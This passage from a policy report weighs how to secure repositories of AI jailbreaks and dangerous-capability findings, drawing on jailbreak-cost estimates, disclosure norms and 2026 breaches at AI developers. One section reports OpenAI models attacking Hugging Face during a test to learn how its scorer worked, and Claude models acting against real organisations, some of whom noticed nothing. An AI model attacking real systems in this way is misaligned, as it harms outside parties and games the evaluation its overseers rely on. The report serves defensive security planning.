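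Even FAR.AI's own components might be enough. They allow more than 100 million combinations, of which the random search tried 1,000. If one in 10,000 worked, a search of that size would miss all of them about 90% of the time, but the full set would still contain at least 10,000 working jailbreaks, many of them near-copies of each other. So jailbreaks for a well-defended model may be plentiful but hard to find.

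The dollar figures also leave out the risk of discovery, since the developer of a hosted model receives every failed attempt and may close the account. Someone who steals a tested jailbreak can skip those failed attempts, and a cautious attacker may value that more than the money saved.

### Hosted models, downloaded models and stored text

The developer of a hosted model can distribute a repair faster than software makers usually can. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took to reach Android. Half of the fixes arrived in the monthly versions of Android's shared kernel within 21.5 days, but 8.5% were still missing after 90 days. On Google's Pixel phones, the median delay was 181 days, although that figure is based on only eight cases. Users of a hosted model don't have to install anything, so a delay like the one that let WannaCry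 spread can't occur.

Releasing a model's weights gives up this advantage. The UK AI Security Institute explains that anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse and switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't patch weaknesses found later. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a Chinese model whose weights are now public. The model gave harmful help in 0.3% of cases when asked directly, and in up to 99.4% once the researchers bypassed its safeguards. They did not need a different bypass for each area. These figures count willing answers, which may not all be correct or useful.

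A stolen jailbreak for a downloaded model would keep working as long as people kept copies of the model, but it would add little, because they could remove the safeguards anyway. Jailbreaks are more valuable for hosted models that can do things no downloadable model can.

That lead doesn't last long. The UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays about the same, an open model will be able to write by next summer what only the best closed model can write today. Harmful text stolen now would still be dangerous then, but people other than the thief could get it too.

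This limit is rough, because the gap comes from general tests and could be wider for biological weapons, especially if the makers of open models remove dangerous material from their training data. The institute saw early evidence that such filtering can prevent a model from learning harmful skills without making it worse at other things, but did not know how reliable the method was. A few months could also be long enough for someone to do great harm.

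### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about borrowed norms

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics who wanted immediate release also borrowed arguments from that field, such as that secrecy only delays attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that lessons about software flaws might not apply to AI research.

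They argued that publishing a dangerous finding does less harm if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it, and more good if defenders learn something new, an effective fix exists and the fix is easy to spread. In their view, software flaws usually meet these conditions well, because a maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

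To Shevlane and Dafoe, AI misuse looked harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social habits, which can't be patched. In one case they cite, criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

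A jailbreak differs from the research they had in mind, since it is a weakness in a product whose developer can repair it. Their comparisons with other fields nevertheless fit the contents of a repository quite well:

- A jailbreak for a hosted model resembles a flaw in a website, where a fix takes effect for everyone immediately.
- A weakness in a downloaded model resembles the flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003, which building owners could fully remove only by replacing the locks.
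- Stored instructions for a weapon resemble research on nuclear weapons or dangerous viruses, which may help an attacker far more than a defender.

Shevlane and Dafoe's caution holds up best for stored outputs and downloaded models. For hosted models the newer evidence is mixed, because a fix reaches users faster than a software patch does but is less complete, as the 99% figure for Fable 5 shows. Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. But Shevlane and Dafoe were too optimistic about software. The delays on Pixel phones and the unpatched computers that WannaCry infected show that distributing a fix can be slow even when the fix is easy.

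Models now differ greatly in how likely it is that attackers already know a given jailbreak. The chance is high for a jailbreak that costs $58 to find and probably low for a new one against Fable 5, so a single norm for disclosing jailbreaks would suit some findings badly.

Theft is also worse than publication by their reasoning, because defenders can learn from a published finding but not from one stolen in secret. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. That group is probably large for a universal jailbreak against a strong model, because the text took an expert hours to develop but may take little skill to use. Stored laboratory instructions would help fewer people, since the reader still needs equipment and practical skill.

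### How much a stolen collection adds to what is already public

Many jailbreaks are on public forums, and some are for sale. FAR.AI says that about 15 minutes of internet searching would turn up the components of some jailbreaks that worked in its tests. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a criminal called Trim who posted a jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026. By 21 June, Trim was marketing an automated attack tool built on the same methods, using access to Claude bought for $4. With so much available, a thief might learn little from a stolen collection of jailbreaks.

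The Fable episode supports this objection. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If this is right, someone who stole that jailbreak would have gained almost nothing. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to check the comparison.

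Anthropic has built the same idea into its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which measures danger against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a jailbroken model that found the flaw would have given an attacker something no other tool offered. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. On this scale, a repository entry can drop to zero severity even if nobody fixes the model.

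But a theft can also raise an entry's severity. The scale gives full marks for discoverability to a technique that is public and none to one that a trusted reporter has kept secret. An unreleased jailbreak may have a moderate score only because nobody outside the repository knows it. The scale also allows a higher grade when the problem has no quick fix.

Most of a collection's value is likely to lie in the few jailbreaks that are hardest to find. Suppose a collection holds 990 jailbreaks that would each cost $58 to find again and ten that would each cost $14,000. The ten make up 1% of the entries but 71% of the $197,420 it would cost to replace the whole collection. FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard jailbreaks are to find and are not market prices. Still, the example suggests that counting public jailbreaks is a poor way to judge what a thief would gain.

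Trim's tool suggests that even entries worth little individually have some value as a set. The methods had been free on a forum for 12 weeks, yet Trim still saw a market for a product that combined them. A repository would offer a thief something similar, with the testing and sorting already done. It is not known whether anyone paid for Trim's tool or how well it worked.

The objection probably holds for most entries in a typical collection, but not for the few that matter most, which are unreleased and unfixed jailbreaks that work across many harmful requests on the most capable hosted models. These resemble zero-days more closely than anything else in the repository does, and they lose their value in the same way, because the developer can block them quickly once it knows about the theft. If the developer failed to notice the theft for a year, as the CIA did, the thief could keep using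 any jailbreaks the developer had not found and fixed for other reasons.

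## Security incidents at AI developers and their contractors

Four incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly AI developers notice intruders and which suppliers they get in through. According to the companies and journalists who described the incidents, none involved the theft of a collection of jailbreaks or confidential dangerous-capability results. In the closest case, AI models reached data that appeared related to a cybersecurity test.

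| 2026 | What the intruder reached | Intruder | Weak party | Time before the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | use of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model | a private online group | a contractor of Anthropic | up to two weeks |
| July | data on Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI models under test | OpenAI's test environment and Hugging Face | about a week |
| July | OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and internal code | Hacktron, a security company | the host of OpenAI's public forum, and OpenAI's login system | a few hours |
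| October | Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages | Cathedral, a security start-up | suppliers of business software | less than a day |

These times are much shorter than the 11 months that Mozilla took to notice its intruder and the 20 months that F5 took, but most of the intruders in the table did not want to stay hidden. Hacktron and Cathedral reported themselves, and the group using Mythos Preview gave a demonstration to journalists. A spy would have done neither, so the table is little help in estimating how long a quiet theft would go unnoticed.

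### Two weeks of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to about 50 organisations, because in tests the model had found thousands of zero-days and written working exploits for some. A small group that gathers information about unreleased models on a private Discord channel began using it the same day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* summarises a Bloomberg report of 21 April. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration for that report. An employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped the group.

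Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the contractor's environment. A second supplier may also have contributed. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group used information other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

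The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model. The claim that the group did no harm is less well supported, because it probably comes from the group itself. Its members reportedly said they were curious, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic could check that claim if it kept records of their conversations with the model.

Someone with access to such a model can use it to build a store of vulnerabilities without gaining access to an existing one. In two weeks, the group could have used Mythos Preview to build its own collection of unpatched flaws, separate from the one Project Glasswing was gathering.

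David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up in a group that large. If 2,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 18%, and if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be about 86%. A jailbreak collection shared among the Frontier Model Forum's members would carry the same kind of risk, although fewer people might need access.

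Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could obtain the model, China must already have done so, but this is a guess. The group apparently had help from a contractor's employee. Most outsiders lack such help, though an intelligence service could try to recruit such an employee.

### Models that attacked real companies during tests

In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and reached data that appeared related to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI (2026) said the models were seeking the test's answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research reached a different conclusion: the models already had a way to produce answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI found evidence of its models' role on 20 July, a week after the attack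 peaked and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures at the end of the month. It had reviewed 141,006 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had acted against real organisations instead of simulated ones. UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* reports that two of the three organisations did not know about this until Anthropic contacted them.

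Three cases in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, so such failures are rare. But two of the three targets had apparently noticed nothing, which is more worrying for anyone guarding a store of dangerous findings. Three targets is a very small sample, and the models may have done little that a target would notice. Still, these were real organisations, and a malicious intruder would not have contacted them afterwards.

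Anthropic, quoted by Fortune (2026), said in its defence that developers test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do. This is a fair argument for testing, but it also means that the organisations testing the most capable models handle them when people understand them least.

### One testing vendor for several developers

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 11 August 2026) reported that incidents at the three developers involved one company, Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The report concerned the containment of models during tests and did not describe a theft from Irregular. Irregular's link to all three developers does not show that it was at fault. But a company that tests models for several competitors may well hold sensitive findings about all of them.

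Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an idea of what those findings are. In one set of tests, FrontierCyber, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the highest grade.

Those scores are public, so a thief would want the records behind them. FrontierCyber tests models on real software and hardware, and a model that succeeds may have found a flaw the vendor does not know about. Irregular may therefore hold zero-days as well as capability results, at least until vendors release patches.

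A testing organisation can also have access to a model with its safeguards switched off, which is more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's latest models in this state. Someone who took over a tester's access might also be able to use a model that was not yet available to the public.

Whether sharing a vendor increases the risk depends on what the thief wants. Suppose three developers use separate vendors, each with an independent 5% chance of being robbed in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 14%, and the chance that all three developers lose findings is one in 8,000. If the developers instead share one equally secure vendor, the chance of a theft falls to 5%, but any theft exposes all three.

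A criminal may need only one working jailbreak for one strong model. Using a shared vendor is safer against that threat because there are fewer places to steal from. A foreign intelligence service trying to compare the leading developers would gain much more from the combined collection. Anyone looking for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models would too, if the vendor had recorded which ones do.

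The assumption of equal security may also be wrong. A vendor with three large clients can afford better protection than three small vendors could, but its store is a more attractive target. In both arrangements, the vendor's copy is in addition to whatever the developers keep themselves.

### Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code

On 25 July, researchers at Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach the company's internal code. Their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), says that the effort took less than 72 hours and that they used Anthropic's Claude models to look for flaws. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main internal code repository.

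Hacktron reported the problem a few hours after first getting in, before it had reached the employees' accounts. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after that report, which is very fast by the standards of the software makers whose bug databases were broken into. But Hacktron's timeline covers only its own intrusion, so it does not rule out that someone else had used the same weaknesses earlier.

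OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 and marked the report as resolved, so it evidently accepted that the finding was real. But it disputed that Hacktron had permission to test the forum, which a company called Discourse hosts. OpenAI said its bounty programme excluded such testing and the award recognised only the finding on OpenAI's side.

The payment was small for the access Hacktron had gained. The first contract in the Trenchant thefts was worth about $240,000, or 37 times as much. A broker might have offered much less for a way into one company than for exploits for widely used products. Even so, anyone willing to sell to a criminal or a government would have had little financial reason to accept the bounty.

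The researchers may have been able to reach OpenAI's stored jailbreaks. OpenAI says it checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, which means it keeps at least some of them in a form ready to run. Software teams often store such tests next to the code they check. It is not public whether OpenAI does this, and the researchers stopped testing once they had proved their access.

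### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral, founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents breached the systems in under 12 hours. Most of what is known comes from a draft of Cathedral's report that the Washington Post reviewed and from Anthropic's replies to the newspaper.

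The two companies broadly agree on what the agents reached. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details and some basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

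The 12 hours also need context, because Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to business software from other companies. This suggests that Anthropic protected its own systems considerably better than the tools around them. A store inside those systems might have been safe, but only if its contents stayed there.

Staff conversations are an obvious way for dangerous AI findings to leak. The Slack messages that Cathedral saw included discussion of advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article. An engineer who pastes a jailbreak into a chat to ask a colleague about it creates a copy outside the store, protected only by the chat service's security. It is not public whether any of the messages Cathedral saw contained dangerous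 findings.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how well Anthropic responded and about the intrusion's significance. In statements quoted by Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It said it had blocked the access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the bounty programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

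The accusation of incomplete disclosure is some evidence that Anthropic's monitoring worked, because Anthropic could hardly know what Cathedral had left out unless its own records showed it. But "some of the activity" also implies that Anthropic missed the rest at the time.

Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. One of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI coding company Cognition who reviewed the report at the Post's invitation, probably gave the most useful opinion. According to 凤凰网, he thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that outside software is a difficult risk for every company, and that Anthropic could have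 managed its suppliers better.

### What a break-in by an AI model costs

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published a measured cost of breaking into a well-defended network, which the earlier cases lack. The network, Zero Energy, simulates a company's systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

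| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra was about $11 an hour, far less than a skilled human attacker would charge. The model succeeded in all 12 runs. It may still fail sometimes, but its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed in all 12 runs only 5% of the time.

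Progress has been quick. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. The institute's chief executive said it had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

The models' task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that a member of the public could break into a real company's network by pointing the model at it. But each of these three conditions has a different effect on how hard it would be to attack a store.

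The extra starting access is probably the least reassuring of the three. An attacker needs a first foothold, and the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show how many outside companies could provide one. Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into real business systems that their owner was monitoring, although they did not reach the most sensitive ones.

The absence of defenders matters more. Suppose a real store is so much harder to rob that only one attempt in 100 succeeds. Each success would then cost an average of $16,800, still only 7% of the first Trenchant contract. But the attacker would also have to fail about 99 times without anyone responding. If the defenders had a 10% chance of catching each failed attempt, the chance of all 99 going unnoticed would be about 0.003%. The cost of computing no longer protects a store, so its security depends almost entirely on whether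 someone is watching it and can act in time.

The low price also lets an intruder attack many stores at once and keep whatever turns up. The intruder might try a developer, its testing vendors and each of its contractors, and would need only one of them to be inattentive. Past thefts therefore probably understate the future risk, because each attempt then took hours of a skilled person's work. However, for a few hundred dollars, a company could have the same models attack its own store every month and fix the weaknesses they find. This would not help against insiders such as the Trenchant executive.

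Getting past the safeguards may be an outsider's largest expense. FAR.AI's lower limit for the cost of finding a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,000. If a jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same, finding it would account for about 99% of the cost of a first break-in, and the attack itself the rest. OpenAI would also have a median of 15 hours to notice what its model was doing and close the account.

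This protection is temporary. If open models keep trailing closed ones by the usual lag, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's result between about March and July 2027. Until then, a thief who stole a jailbreak that gets a strong hosted model to help with cyberattacks would avoid most of the cost of later break-ins, including those at other stores.

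## Designing a repository: policy disputes and the case for each safeguard

Two policy disputes about unfixed software flaws bear on how to design a repository of AI findings. The US dispute is over flaws that government agencies discover and may want to keep secret. The EU dispute is over flaws that companies must report to the authorities before a patch exists.

### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

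US officials make these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the Obama administration established. The Trump administration published the charter for the process on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The Washington Times (2017) linked the timing to growing concern about hoarded exploits and the loss of classified hacking tools.

An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a review board drawn from ten departments and agencies. Some members, such as the CIA and the Department of Defense, may want to use the flaw. Others, such as the Department of Commerce, have more reason to want it fixed. The NSA provides the secretariat. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot, and a member that loses can take the matter to the National Security Council. The charter lists four groups of considerations:

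- defence, including how widely people use the product, how likely adversaries are to discover or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a patch;
- the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations;
- the government's relations with industry;
- its relations with other countries.

If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that agencies need to keep some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

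*OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), from the Open Technology Institute, welcomed the charter's publication but called the process highly secretive. The charter lets agreements with private companies or foreign partners limit what the government may disclose. A flaw bought from a contractor such as Trenchant could fall under such an agreement. The charter is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. The first public figures show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which the board had first reviewed in an earlier year. They omit the number it kept, so outsiders still can't tell how the board weighs disclosing flaws against keeping them.

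The question of whether adversaries might acquire a flaw is broad enough to cover theft. To answer it honestly for EternalBlue, the board would have had to estimate how likely the NSA was to lose its own tools, while the NSA ran the secretariat.

A government repository of jailbreaks would face a similar conflict if intelligence agencies could read it. An agency might prefer that a jailbreak for a foreign model go unfixed, and developers who suspected this would probably report less. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value when contributors fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Fear of offensive use would presumably have the same effect. The simplest remedy is to forbid the repository's operator and recipients from using its contents offensively, and to have somebody outside the intelligence services check that they comply.

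### Europe's 24-hour reporting duty

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the European Union. Its 2022 draft required makers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a product, even if no patch existed.

In an open letter on 3 October 2023, 56 experts objected. They included people from Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro, according to EFF, which also signed. Their letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of agencies would have a real-time database of unfixed flaws, "a tempting target for malicious actors". The signatories also feared that governments would use the reports for spying, and that makers would be less willing to hear from researchers if every finding led to many notifications.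 They pointed out that the draft already required makers to fix flaws without delay.

They asked the EU to drop or change the reporting duty. Under their alternative, makers would report a flaw only after a fix was public, and within 72 hours of its release. Agencies could not use the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks. Exploitation by good-faith researchers would not trigger the duty. The rules would use an existing international standard on disclosure as their baseline.

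They got part of this, as the duty now covers only flaws that a malicious actor is exploiting, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the deadline for an early warning is still 24 hours. The maker must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of such a flaw, and a final report within 14 days of a fix.

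The other concession concerns who sees a report. A maker files it with one national computer security incident response team, which normally passes it to the teams in every other member state where the product is on sale. For a product sold throughout the EU, 27 national teams and ENISA would receive it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows the first team to delay passing it on when the risk of doing so outweighs the benefit and handling restrictions would not be enough. At least one of four conditions must also hold:

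- the maker expects to have a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours;
- the report contains enough information for someone to create an exploit;
- a partial version would give the other teams what they need to protect people;
- the team is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure.

The first team can also withhold a report from a single national team that has suffered a breach or seems unable to keep it confidential. If the reporting platform itself has suffered a breach, the regulation's preamble recommends not using it, but the binding article merely allows the team to stop using it.

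These delays don't apply to ENISA, which normally gets each report at the same time as the first national team. A maker can restrict ENISA's view only in particularly exceptional circumstances, and only for the 72-hour notification. Even then, ENISA learns that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit and that the maker has invoked security grounds. The rules therefore limit how far copies spread, but ENISA still holds most of the material that makes it a target.

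That target is less valuable than the letter's readers may have imagined, because makers must report only flaws that attackers already know. The signatories also concede that the reports don't require a full technical assessment. Stealing the reports would add less danger than stealing the NSA's zero-days, although it could spread a flaw from one attacker to many. The signatories argued that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. The European Commission thinks that reports rarely contain enough detail for an unskilled attacker. Both may be right, but AI agents can now build exploits from public clues, so more people can do what only skilled attackers could do in 2023.

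### Reporting since September 2026

The duty and the platform both took effect on 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that makers must type each notification into a web form, because the first version has no interface for automatic submission. Each maker can have one main representative and up to 20 others, all using multi-factor authentication to log in. A representative whose link to the company is still unconfirmed can file up to 20 notifications. This allowance avoids delaying urgent warnings but leaves some room for false ones.

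AISLE, the firm that found an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic reported it, reviewed the platform's code with AI before the launch and announced that it would continue to do so (AISLE, 2026). These reviews are a sensible precaution, but a supplier's press release is weak evidence of how secure the platform is.

Companies and governments were less ready. Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a statement the German industry association issued the day before the duty began, reported that only three in ten companies had prepared. Balling's *Bundestag stimmt über Gesetzentwurf zur Cybersicherheit ab* (2026) reported that the German parliament was not due to vote on its implementing law until 15 October, 34 days after the duty began. On 1 December, heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarised the German government's first assessment that the reporting processes were running but there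 were gaps in testing bodies and capacity.

The platform has operated for less than three months, too short a time to show whether it is too tempting a target. ENISA also plans to accept voluntary reports of vulnerabilities and near misses later, according to Markovic. The platform could then hold flaws that no attacker knows about, and a theft would do much more harm.

### One store, several stores or an index

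Both published proposals for handling outsiders' reports of AI flaws, the Disclosure Coordination Center and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse, rely on a central body. A single operator could pay for staff to watch the store day and night, which matters more now that an AI model can attempt a break-in for a few hundred dollars. It could also make one person responsible for security, since the CIA task force found that nobody was. If two reports concerned the same weakness, the operator could recognise this and warn every affected developer at once.

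The main objection to a central store is that a single theft could take every entry, and the thief may be the person in charge. Developers would also still hold their own copies, because they need a jailbreak's text to test their models and train filters. Suppose each holder has an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in a year. An entry that one developer keeps to itself has a 1% chance of leaking. If the developer shares it with five others through a central body, seven holders have copies, including the central body, and the chance of a leak rises to 6.8%.

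Separate stores limit each theft to one company's findings and let each company restrict access to staff it knows. Their biggest drawback is that other developers go unwarned. At least 116 of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test were universal on both Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. If Google had discovered them and told nobody, SpaceXAI would not have known that they worked on its model. Attackers could still have found some of them for less than $300 each.

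This drawback is greatest for jailbreaks that are easy to find, which also do the least harm if they leak. A rare jailbreak for a well-defended model might also work on weaker ones, but a developer whose model already has dozens of easily found jailbreaks gains little from blocking one more. It therefore makes sense to share common jailbreaks widely and to send rare ones only to developers who need them urgently.

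An index would record that a finding exists, who holds it, which models it affects and how severe it is. A developer that saw its model listed would ask the holder for the text. ENISA's restricted view of a sensitive report is a small working example. Thieves who stole the index would learn which holders to target and which models are weak. The letter's argument about reconstructing a flaw from knowledge that it exists also applies, especially if the index describes the type of weakness. A developer can also be left waiting for the text, which it needs because it cannot build a filter from a severity grade. The holder would therefore need a deadline for answering requests, perhaps 24 hours for the most severe entries.

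Jailbreaks seem better kept in separate stores, with a sparse index and a duty to send the text directly to affected developers, than in a central store. The case for separate stores is weaker for dangerous-capability results, because most recipients need only a summary, and a leak from a central collection of summaries would do much less harm.

### Checking the list without reading it

SecureDNA, a non-profit screening system for synthetic DNA, has dealt with a similar problem. Companies that make DNA to order need to check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus, but a readable list of dangerous sequences could help people who want to cause harm, and customers don't want outsiders to see their orders.

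SecureDNA uses a cryptographic method that hides both the order and the list of dangerous sequences. It stores each dangerous sequence h only as H(h)^k, where H turns a sequence into a number-like value and k is a secret key. Several servers hold separate shares of the key. To check a sequence x, the DNA company computes H(x), disguises it with a random number r, and sends the servers H(x)^r. The servers apply their shares of the key and return H(x)^(rk). The company then removes r to get H(x)^k, which matches an entry in the database only if x is on the list. The servers never receive x itself, and a thief who copied the database without the key could not read it.

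A repository could use the same method to let a developer check whether someone had already reported a jailbreak, without either side revealing its text. But the method needs an exact match, and changing one word of a jailbreak would produce a different value. SecureDNA partly gets around this by adding likely variants of dangerous sequences in advance. That would be much harder for ordinary language, which has many more ways to say the same thing.

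It might work better for an index with fixed categories, such as the name of a model combined with a type of weakness. But 200 models and 50 types would give only 10,000 combinations, so a member with unlimited queries could try them all and reconstruct the index. The operator would have to limit queries and watch for systematic searching. The method also can't deliver a jailbreak to the developer who has to fix it, so somebody must still store the text.

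### What the store should contain

**Storing less.** The Shadow Brokers' files included tools, presentations and evidence of operations against banks. If the NSA had stored the documents separately from the tools, the thief might have revealed less about the agency's work. Storing less would not have prevented WannaCry, though, because EternalBlue was one of the NSA's most valuable tools and the agency would have kept it regardless.

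The harmful answers that researchers attach as evidence are the easiest items to leave out of an AI repository. A specialist could check an answer, record that it was accurate and delete it. But nobody could then recheck a disputed assessment without producing the answer again, and developers would lose examples for training classifiers to recognise harmful output.

**Separating working material from summaries.** A repository can keep jailbreak texts in a vault with its own staff and passwords, and put severity grades and repair status in a record that more people can read. The CIA's "Gold" folder was better protected and probably wasn't stolen, which is some evidence for separation, though the folder's size may have protected it instead. Separation would not have stopped the Trenchant executive, who had access to the whole secure network. It also slows repairs, because an engineer has to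 request the text before reproducing the problem.

The EU's rules are a useful model. A national team can share a partial report first, but must send the full one once a fix or other effective protection is available. An AI repository could permanently limit recipients to partial reports if they only need to assess a risk.

**Setting deletion dates.** Users of the CIA's development network could reach old data indefinitely, and the NSA files that the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017 dated from 2013 or earlier. A deletion date would reduce what an intruder finds. It would not have protected Firefox users from the flaw that somebody used against them, because that flaw was still unfixed when an intruder read about it.

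Developers test new models against old jailbreaks, so deleting those jailbreaks could let an old weakness return unnoticed. California also requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years. A reasonable compromise is to move a jailbreak offline once every affected developer has fixed it, and to delete harmful answers much sooner. A jailbreak for a downloaded model may never be fixed, so the repository would also need a set date for moving it offline.

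### Who can open it

**Limiting administrator access.** Developers on the CIA's network shared administrator passwords, and Joshua Schulte used administrator powers to copy the archives. Giving fewer people those powers would have made his theft harder. It would not have helped at Trenchant, where the thief was the general manager, who would have been among the last people to lose access.

Requiring two people to approve any bulk copy would address both cases better. Someone who wanted the whole store would then need an accomplice or a second person's credentials. The requirement would cause delays, particularly at night or when a developer needs many entries in an emergency. An emergency procedure with one approver would solve that problem, but a thief could fake an emergency to use it.

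**Logging reads.** Mozilla could tell from its logs exactly which entries an intruder had opened. But logs did not expose the Trenchant executive, who was entitled to review them. At the CIA, Schulte deleted hundreds of log files. The logs therefore need to be kept where the store's administrators cannot change them, and an outsider should be able to inspect them.

Logs also have to be kept long enough. F5's intruder had access for well over a year, and Mozilla's may have too, so logs kept for only a year could have missed the start of both intrusions. Keeping them for three years would be safer, and storing that much text costs little.

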